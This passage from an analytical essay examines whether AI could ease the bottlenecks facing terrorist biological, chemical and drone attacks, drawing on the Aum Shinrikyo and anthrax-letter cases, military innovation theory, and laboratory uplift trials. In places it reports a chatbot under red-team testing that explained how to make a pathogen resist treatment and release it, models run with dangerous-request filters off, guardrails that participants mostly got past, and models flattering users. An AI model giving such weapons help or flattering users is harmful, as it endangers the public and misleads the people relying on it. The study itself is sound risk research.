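Endo's case is harder to judge. A model would have given him the second opinion he couldn't get because of secrecy, and it might also have offered much more than textbook facts. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an unreleased chatbot explained to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired in 2025 to test it, how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, and described in detail how to release it.

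According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers responded to such reports that many of the tests used earlier models and that newer ones would refuse the most serious requests. Experts added that an attacker would still need controlled materials and repeated practice. Brent and McKelvey, who think tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier, would presumably expect a model to talk someone like Endo through much of the work. Danzig's comparison with learning a sport suggests the opposite. Aum's history can't settle this, because Endo failed without a good teacher and we don't know how he would have done with one.

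It is also uncertain whether anyone in the cult would have listened to a model. Danzig told VICE that life in the cult left members "without any independent reference". A model could in principle have provided one, and Nakagawa could have asked it in private about Endo's claims. But he would then have had to take the answer to Murai or Asahara, who ignored their own chemist and could just as easily have ignored the model's answer.

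Asahara might have asked the model himself instead of relying on deputies who exaggerated their progress. An accurate answer could have saved him years. But models tend to agree too readily with users and produce overoptimistic plans, and Asahara believed he was a messiah. A model that flattered him as his deputies did would have made the problem worse.

### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations in New York and two senators in Washington. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI spent 600,000 investigator hours on the case. The Justice Department closed it in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. Ivins had killed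 himself in July 2008, so the case against him never went to trial.

Much of the scientific evidence concerned a flask of anthrax spores at the institute. Spores in the letters shared unusual genetic variants with spores in the flask, and the Justice Department concluded that the letter spores came from the flask. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent assessment requested by the FBI, agreed that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source. But it found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, because the same variants might have arisen independently and the investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously.

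The committee also wanted a closer look at samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some tests of these samples had found traces of the same strain, but not consistently. The committee took no position on whether Ivins or anyone else was guilty, and it did not review the rest of the criminal investigation. Its chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions but less definitive than the FBI had stated.

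The committee could not determine how hard the powder was to make, which is the question that matters most for the argument about bottlenecks. It estimated that the work might have taken from a few days to several months, and it could reach no significant conclusion about the skill required. It found no genetic engineering and no evidence that anyone had added a substance to help the powder spread. But if the spores did come from the flask, someone must have grown and purified more of them, so the attacker needed at least some practical laboratory skill.

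If the FBI is right, one expert with access to a laboratory carried out the attack alone, so such work does not always take a team. But Ivins still relied on an institution, which had trained him, given him a laboratory and kept a supply of the bacterium. He also had far less to hide than Endo did, because people at the institute handled anthrax as part of their jobs and he had to conceal only his purpose.

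An AI model would probably have made little difference to someone in Bruce Ivins's position, who already had the knowledge, the materials and a reason to be in the laboratory. An outsider would have more to learn from a model, but would still lack the materials and the laboratory. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger from insiders than of what AI could do for everyone else. If the FBI is wrong that Ivins mailed the letters, we can learn even less from it, because nobody knows how many people took part or what training they had.

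### Comparing the two

The two cases differ in too many ways to separate the effects of organization and expertise. Aum had a large organization but little relevant expertise in biology, while Ivins, if he was guilty, had the expertise and needed no organization of his own. Comparing a well-run group of amateurs with a badly run group of experts would help, but there is no known case of either outside government. The Soviet programme is the closest example of a badly run group of experts, and it produced weapons, though with a state's money and decades of work.

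The two cases also differ in scale, since Aum wanted to kill enormous numbers of people and the letters killed five. The letters are therefore evidence that one trained person can carry out a small biological attack, but not that one person can carry out a catastrophic one.

Two known cases also can't show how often such attempts succeed. If 50 small groups had tried to grow something dangerous in the 1990s and quietly given up, the public record would look much the same. Yet Aum, whose leader got some of his ideas from television cartoons, has had a disproportionate influence on how people think about this threat. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, notes that for security services and policymakers, Aum remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism even after the attacks of 11 September.

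Aum shows that money, determination and university graduates are not always enough to succeed. If the FBI is right about the anthrax letters, a small attack does not require a group. Neither attacker had AI, so any claim about what it would have changed depends on other evidence.

If the FBI is right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, both attackers had somewhere to work undisturbed. Aum had the legal protection of a registered religion. Japan had no law against making poison gas, and the police did little even after finding a cult badge in the murdered lawyer's home. Ivins had a government laboratory. *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) compares Aum with the Islamic State and concludes that a safe haven and the ability to change technical approach each make a chemical weapons effort more likely. A model could help a group find a new approach, but it can't provide a safe place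 to work. Even in Aum's case, a few arrests and one newspaper story led the leaders to dismantle or destroy much of what they had built.

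## How militaries and armed groups adopt new technology

Two attempts at biological attack are too few to show what usually holds violent groups back. Armies and armed groups often adopt technology more ordinary than biological weapons, and researchers have compared how hundreds of them did it. This research is relevant to the bottleneck question because organizations with access to the same technology often get very different results from it.

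The best-known explanation is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, an adopter needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity. It depends mostly on the cost of each unit and is lower for technology that also has civilian uses. The second is organizational capital. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz assesses this by how broadly an armed force defines its task in its own documents, how much of its budget it spends on experiments, and how long ago a change of regime or a lost war last forced it to start afresh.

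Suppose an innovation requires money *m* and organizational capital *c*, and an adopter has *M* and *C*. According to the theory, adoption should succeed only if *M* ≥ *m* and *C* ≥ *c*. Extra money can't make up for an organization that won't change, just as better knowledge didn't help in the four-stage example when the weakest stage decided the outcome.

Organizational capital differs from organizational capacity, which is the ability to divide labour, keep knowledge and stay hidden. A large, disciplined group with settled habits may have plenty of capacity but very little capital. A new group may be free to try anything but lack the capacity to carry it out.

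### Four innovations

Horowitz chose four cases that differ in cost and in how much they disrupt the adopter.

| Innovation | Cost | Change it demands | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets of all-big-gun battleships | Medium | Medium | Leading navies, including newcomers such as Germany |
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few navies on a large scale |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states, though others could have afforded them |
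| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly newer groups |

The British battleship *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that this helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

Aircraft carriers are a clearer example of habit hindering adoption. The Royal Navy invented them in 1918 but used their planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) adds that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and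 anti-ship missiles.

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but even a crude one gives its owner enormous power without much reorganization. Horowitz expects more states to be able to afford them as information spreads and more scientists gain experience. Many states that could build them have chosen to rely on American protection instead.

The low rating for organizational change refers to the armed force that receives the bomb. The Manhattan Project required a huge organizational effort, but the theory treats that effort mostly as a cost. A biological weapon could likewise require little organization to release but a great deal to make. We therefore can't use the theory to judge whether a small group could build one.

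The Yale reviewer also finds organizational capital, the theory's central concept, poorly defined. Horowitz infers how much of it an innovation requires from the characteristics of the first organization to use that innovation. Without an independent measure, analysts may conclude that a state had enough simply because it succeeded. The reviewer adds that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, which suggests that a sufficiently determined government may find the means.

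### Which groups took up suicide bombing

Suicide bombing allows a better test, because there are far more armed groups than navies. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) cites an estimate of $150 for the materials of one bomb, so almost any group should be able to afford one. The organizational demands are much greater. A group that has always taught its members to avoid capture must find and prepare people to die, and it loses what they knew. Hamas at first used trained members, then switched to recruiting outsiders for particular attacks.

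Horowitz started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006, from a database compiled by RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. To exclude groups that barely existed, he kept only those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. That left 233 groups, 41 of which had used suicide bombing. He then applied logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, and used a group's age as his measure of organizational capital.

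In the model that also accounts for a group's motives, location and ties, a group that is ten years older has about 38 percent lower odds of adoption (the coefficient is −0.048 a year, and e^−0.48 is about 0.62). A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplies the odds by about 6.5. In another model, which lets the effect of age differ between religious and other groups, religious groups had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting in their first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. Other groups had less than a 10 percent chance at any age, and their decline with age was not statistically significant.

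Horowitz's explanation is that older groups have more people who can block a change and more commanders whose standing depends on the old methods. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA to successful businesses stuck in their routines. Of the three, only the PLO adopted suicide terrorism, through its Fatah faction, almost two decades after the tactic appeared.

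The IRA and ETA are awkward examples, though, because neither was a religious group in the data, and age had no significant effect on non-religious groups. For the IRA, Horowitz relies instead on the criteria it used to judge its own operations, which included its members' safety and low civilian casualties. A group with those criteria might reject suicide bombing no matter how flexible it was.

### Unable or unwilling

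Gilli and Gilli (2014) reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, they later defended this conclusion against Horowitz's reply.

Their most damaging point is that Horowitz counted every group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had disappeared long before. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year therefore got an age of 23, although it had hardly had time to develop a bureaucracy. The measure really records when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible than older ones, or they may have formed when suicide bombing was already an obvious choice.

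Horowitz replied that the theory's core prediction compares groups founded before suicide bombing began in the early 1980s with groups founded afterward. That answers the complaint about coding, but it worsens the bigger problem, which is that the difference between groups could come entirely from the attacks they saw and could copy. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 saw long campaigns by the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and by Hamas.

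Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the tactic, and so counted unwillingness as inability. They propose that groups turn to suicide bombing when the enemy is too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measured protection by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy army. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic, and once the analysis included mechanization, Horowitz's age measure was no longer significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

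Horowitz points out that Gilli and Gilli's measure also has problems. Tanks are a poor guide to how well a country guards its buses or police stations, and the data stop in 2001, before the decade with the most prominent suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli reply that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (Braun and Genkin, 2014) offers another explanation, that attackers are easier to recruit in cultures that put the group before the individual. With only 41 adopters, the data can't show which explanation is right.

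Horowitz's evidence that groups learn from one another holds up better. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, yet it sent operatives to Hezbollah in Lebanon to study how that group had bombed an American barracks in 1983. Al-Qaeda applied what they learned when it attacked American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Hezbollah also apparently trained some of the 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, whom Israel deported to Lebanon in 1992. The Tamil Tigers, a secular group, trained with groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

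Horowitz finds that nearly every adopter had a link to an earlier one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he counts reading about another group's attacks as an indirect link, and because a group may seek out teachers after it has already decided to adopt. But he is right that nobody would need a teacher if the skill were easy to learn alone, and the al-Qaeda case is hard to explain any other way.

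Gilli and Gilli think organization matters, and they found elsewhere that organizational difficulties limit the spread of drone warfare. Their criticism removes much of the statistical evidence that rigid organization kept armed groups from adopting this tactic, but it doesn't refute the general idea that organization affects adoption.

### Why armed groups stay with what they know

Most armed groups don't innovate much. In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), Adam Dolnik found that they overwhelmingly rely on guns and bombs and tend to change methods only when they have a strong reason to. A small group can lose members, money and reputation in a failed experiment, while familiar methods usually work well enough.

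This conservatism makes the rarity of unusual weapons harder to interpret. If a group has never tried to make a biological weapon, we cannot infer from that whether it could, because it may have had no reason to abandon a method that worked.

Groups that do want a new technology must learn to use it. In a 2001 article on how terrorists acquire technology, RAND researcher Brian Jackson drew on studies of companies to argue that buying a device is only the start, because much of the knowledge needed to use it well is tacit. In a 2005 study of five groups, Jackson and colleagues described organizational learning as acquiring, interpreting, passing on and storing knowledge. A group can fail at any of these, for instance if its one expert is arrested before teaching anyone else.

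The IRA was good at steadily improving its existing methods. It did its own research and training and studied other armed groups. Horowitz claims only that it struggled with changes that cut across those methods. If he is right, a similar group would readily use AI to do its usual work better but might be slow to attempt something AI had newly made possible.

The political scientists Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer, whose findings Zhang relies on, studied what makes groups deadly. They compared the number of people killed by each of 395 groups active between 1998 and 2005. Larger groups and groups with more ties to others killed more people, while a group's age made no clear difference. Asal and Rethemeyer argue that larger groups are deadlier because they can draw on more people's experience and skill.

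The causation could also run the other way, since a group that carries out spectacular attacks draws recruits and allies. Still, the finding counts against the idea that size is mainly a burden. Gilli and Gilli tested Horowitz's suggestion that large groups might be slower to adopt disruptive innovations and found that size had either no effect or a positive one. Horowitz's own tests gave similar results.

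Size creates a different difficulty, which Jacob Shapiro describes in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders and followers often want different things. Followers may steal money, or kill people whose deaths harm the cause, so leaders need to supervise them. But supervision requires messages, accounts and reports, any of which can lead the police to the group. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept detailed records of its pay and spending, and American forces captured many of them.

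The leader of an armed group has to choose between control and secrecy, and the right choice depends on the project. Loose control can be enough for a campaign of simple bombings because each cell can work alone, but a technically difficult project needs somebody to check the work and connect the stages. The tasks where AI would help most therefore also expose the group most. AI agents could reduce the number of followers who need watching, but investigators can seize the agents' logs.

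In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism, argues that violent groups favour technologies that are cheap, versatile, and easy to get, use, move and hide. These are usually established products rather than the newest inventions. A review of the book in War on the Rocks stresses that dynamite and later a mass-produced rifle spread widely because they were cheap and very useful.

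### AI in armed forces

When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018, he had to adapt it because he considers AI an enabling technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. AI has no single unit cost or effect on an organization. Training an advanced model takes expensive hardware, but a finished model is software, which spreads much more easily. Commercial demand should speed up that spread, as it did with railways in the nineteenth century. Horowitz expected AI to narrow the gap between leading militaries and the rest if it spread this way, but he allowed that high computing costs or purely military research could widen it.

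Horowitz also distinguished between uses of AI by how much they would disrupt a military. He argued that Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone footage, should be easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Swarms of cheap drones, however, might threaten the status of the pilots who run an air force. The US military had already declined to fund a drone that could take off and land on carriers by itself, which Horowitz blamed on bureaucratic resistance.

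Eight years later, the part about Maven looks right. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. But Steckler argues these strikes brought no strategic success and didn't change how America fights.

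In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe dispute Horowitz's expectation that AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between stronger and weaker militaries. They argue that a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, changes armed forces slowly, through many small improvements. Because most of the expertise is in civilian industry, militaries that can draw on a strong civilian base benefit most.

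Their main evidence is the history of electricity. The key inventions date from the 1860s to the 1880s, but even the leading militaries did not adopt important electrical equipment widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy took 15 years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Armies also had trouble keeping electricians, who could earn about $100 a month in American civilian jobs but only $40 as army sergeants.

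Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research and led in a few applications, such as electric mines, but it had little civilian industry to draw on. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read its orders. Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, to check whether Russia was behind in everything. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines.

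The submarine comparison is a clever way to separate the effects of a weak electrical industry from those of general poverty or an army that resists change. But it covers only one technology and two countries, and it may not carry over to AI, because an army in 1914 needed its own generators, wires and electricians, whereas anyone with an internet connection can rent a model that someone else has built and maintains.

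Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI and former army aviation officer, explains why adoption can still be slow. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities, and sorted the obstacles to adoption into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial limits, testing, integration and oversight. He illustrates the general problem with the US Army's fitness test, which took 12 years to revise. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* similarly argues that the air force's main challenge is integrating AI rather than inventing it.

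Steckler uses autonomous drones as his case study because they illustrate the bureaucratic, cultural and organizational problems that militaries will have with AI more broadly. He thinks software-only AI is simpler to build and scale, but expects it to face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems too. Several of the obstacles he describes barely apply to armed groups, which have no legislature to satisfy or procurement law to follow. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* asks why Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks while much of the Pentagon struggles with far more time and money. War is probably part of the answer. Steckler expects that a total war against an equally strong enemy would reduce most but not all of the obstacles, and that they would remain significant in a limited war. How slowly a peacetime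 military adopts AI is therefore a poor guide to how fast a small, desperate group will adopt it.

### What the theory predicts for a chatbot

A chatbot costs little or nothing to use, has an enormous civilian market and requires no change in how a group recruits or fights. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that such a technology will spread very quickly. Chatbots also have most of the traits on Cronin's list. But adoption-capacity theory also predicts that an innovation anyone can adopt gives early users only a brief advantage, because rivals and police forces soon have it too.

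Horowitz's theory is about major changes in how organizations fight, which weakens the prediction. Someone who asks a chatbot about a weapon has adopted only the chatbot, and adopting the weapon would still require money, skill and organization. Fast adoption of chatbots by armed groups would therefore be weak evidence that those groups had become more dangerous.

The chatbot matters if it makes the second adoption less demanding. A capable model that didn't refuse might have explained some of what al-Qaeda's operatives travelled to Lebanon to learn from Hezbollah, and it would have helped a group without such contacts even more. It could not have provided people willing to die. It also wouldn't have changed much for the IRA, which knew about suicide bombing and had reasons to reject it.

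The theory suggests that a chatbot should help most when a group wants to do something new, has no contact with anyone who knows how, and has no one who can veto it. A new, small group or a lone attacker fits that description best. Asal and Rethemeyer's results suggest that these attackers are otherwise the least able to kill on a large scale. Whether AI brings them closer to a large group's ability depends on how much of that group's experience a model can supply.

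Using AI agents well, by contrast, may require a group to reorganize its work, as the Chinese-speaking espionage group did when it built a system to run many tasks at once. If Horowitz is right about rigid organizations, some established groups will be slow to reorganize and newer ones will overtake them. But established groups will keep their lead if size helps, as Gilli and Gilli's results suggest it might.

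### Drones

Small commercial drones are the closest recent precedent for armed groups turning a cheap civilian technology to violence. The Islamic State was the first to use them on a large scale as improvised bombers, particularly during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. It used models that anyone could buy in a shop and that hobbyists around the world already owned.

The organization behind its drones set the Islamic State apart. Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found captured documents that included standard forms on which operators recorded the purpose and result of each flight, along with lists of equipment to buy. The group ordered parts through companies in several countries. It also held territory, so its members could build, practise and fail without hiding, which few other armed groups could do.

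Cheap drones still mattered, because before they were on sale, an armed group that wanted to attack from the air generally needed a state to supply the aircraft. The consumer market removed that barrier for everyone at about the same time. After that, regular use of drones depended more on skill and organization.

Mexican cartels followed a few years later. Kempkey and colleagues, using figures from an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, report the number of cartel drone attacks:

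| Period | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

If the second half of 2023 matched the first, the year's total was 520 and attacks more than doubled each year after the initial jump. The cartels had more likely lacked skill than drones, since suitable drones had been on sale for years before 2020. Skill can spread when a trained operator teaches others or rival groups copy what they see. But fighting between cartels may also have given them more reason to attack, and the authorities may have become better at recording drone attacks. The figures also do not include how many attacks did any damage.

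Kempkey and colleagues emphasize what people learn in war zones, such as how to use equipment under real conditions and evade countermeasures. They cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. Those reports appeared in 2025, after the growth in the table, so they can't explain it. But the reports do suggest that the cartels still considered human instruction worth a long and dangerous journey, even though chatbots were widely available. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that so far human skill has spread, not knowledge of AI.

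The war in Ukraine shows a similar shortage. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned vehicles a year. Steckler reports that most of the small attack drones among them are only as effective as their pilots. Every system still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew.

AI has begun to reduce the dependence on skilled drone pilots. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300 per drone, and Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, although the strikes are still not very precise. Part of the gain comes from overcoming jamming, which can cut off even an excellent pilot. But AI guidance probably also replaces some skill that pilots would otherwise need months to learn, and a group that could never have trained enough pilots may be able to buy the module.

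## What laboratory trials of AI assistance have found

A drone's guidance module does part of the pilot's job, but a chatbot can only give advice that someone still has to carry out. Uplift trials measure how much that advice helps. The first well-known trials, by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, tested planning on paper and found no significant benefit from the models of the time. The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial in the summer of 2025.

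### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI.

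The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but almost no instructions. Participants had to work out which methods to use and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked but had to work alone. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

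The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid, and the last was measuring RNA. The three core tasks in between were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and someone who failed any one of them could not complete that process. Hong and colleagues therefore decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three.

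Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

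People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Their error fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that experts forget how much they know. It also suggests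 caution about specialists' opinions of what novices could do with a model, since these virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do with only the internet.

### What the trial can rule out

The main comparison gave P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete all three core tasks. But too few people in either group succeeded to rule out an effect. One more success would have brought the AI group almost level with the other group, and two more would have put it ahead.

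The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. The actual success rate was much lower, which reduced the trial's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect was real. At the observed rate, the power was only about 36 percent for detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent) and 73 percent for detecting a tripling.

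Because nearly everyone failed, the results also had a floor effect, meaning that a pass-or-fail measure couldn't distinguish someone who almost succeeded from someone who never got started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. On 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. A Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effects are given the data, gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

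A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through a whole task. The researchers found that AI helped people get started. For example, people using it asked for their first materials sooner. An early start could help someone with a year to spend, but it could also just mean reaching the hard part sooner.

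After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues designed another analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and a doubling, but not the tripling at the top of the range Amodei gave for mid-2025 models. The two estimates don't directly conflict, though, because Amodei was describing the likelihood of success in several broad areas, not single laboratory tasks.

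In the hypothetical four-stage attack, multiplying the chance of skilled execution by 1.4 would raise the overall chance of success from 0.002 to 0.0028. That increase is much smaller than the fourfold gain from better knowledge in the same example.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Many people took the result to confirm that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

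A later analysis focused on assembling DNA, the one task where the AI group did worse. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, a computational problem that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made hands-on skill seem like the main obstacle.

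But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method to join the pieces. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

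This is important evidence for the view that model capability is the bottleneck, because about half of the failures on this task came from a decision a better model could get right, rather than from the novices' bench skills. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32 percent instead of 16. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who made the right choice may also have been more careful at the bench. Only 18 percent of the AI group produced a virus, so better advice on DNA alone could not have raised the share completing all three tasks above 18 percent.

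The trial also gives some support to the view that novices can learn basic laboratory skills quickly. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, from simple handling, which takes days with a teacher or weeks without one, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a model, although experts had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, almost nobody in either group completed every task in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues may be right about each basic skill and still underestimate how hard it is for one person to combine them.

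### The same generation of models on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a very different result. In this trial, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without models.

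Overall, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, which is nearly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio was 4.16. In the Active Site trial, AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, with an odds ratio of about 1.8.

With models, the novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. They scored 28 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, compared with 22 percent for virologists and 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help. The novices often couldn't tell when a model was right and might have scored higher by copying its answer.

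Much of the difference between the two trials comes from the tasks involved. A model can supply the whole answer to a written test, and a person can hand it in without understanding it. In a laboratory, someone has to follow the model's instructions correctly and notice anything that goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

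The division between digital and physical work is only part of the explanation, because many participants in the Active Site trial failed at a digital step. In the other trial, Zhang and colleagues tested a related task, writing code to design pieces of DNA, and the average score was 78 percent with models of the same generation and 17 percent without. Those participants could program and had a precisely stated problem, whereas the laboratory novices had to recognize that they had such a problem, describe it to the model and provide the right data. A model's usefulness therefore depended on how well someone had already defined the task, which is often a senior colleague's job in a working laboratory.

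Models may have helped people mainly by finding information for them. On one of the computer tasks, a long virology problem, people with models scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the need for a model, because participants no longer had to search for the information. Other faults in that part of the study, including refusals by some models and a missing part of the instructions, make this explanation uncertain.

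Novices may also be poor judges of their own progress. In the trial, when people said they were completely confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time with models and 35 percent without. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could lead to weeks of work on something that was wrong from the start, as happened to Aum Shinrikyo with its harmless anthrax.

Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the study, concluded that the risk depends on both a model's capability and people's skill in using it. Guardrails made little difference in the study, as about 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

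### Experts and newer models

Both trials tested novices with models from 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial that used 2026 models or measured how much AI helps experienced scientists. The only similar laboratory study is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Those with a model did slightly better at a harmless task with bacteria, but ten participants are far too few to show whether the model was the reason.

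Developers have tested how well experts write plans with AI help. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs did about twice as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial, experts using a newer Claude model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Reviewers judged that even the best plan would not fully work. These results support the idea that skilled people benefit from models too, but nobody tried to carry out the plans.

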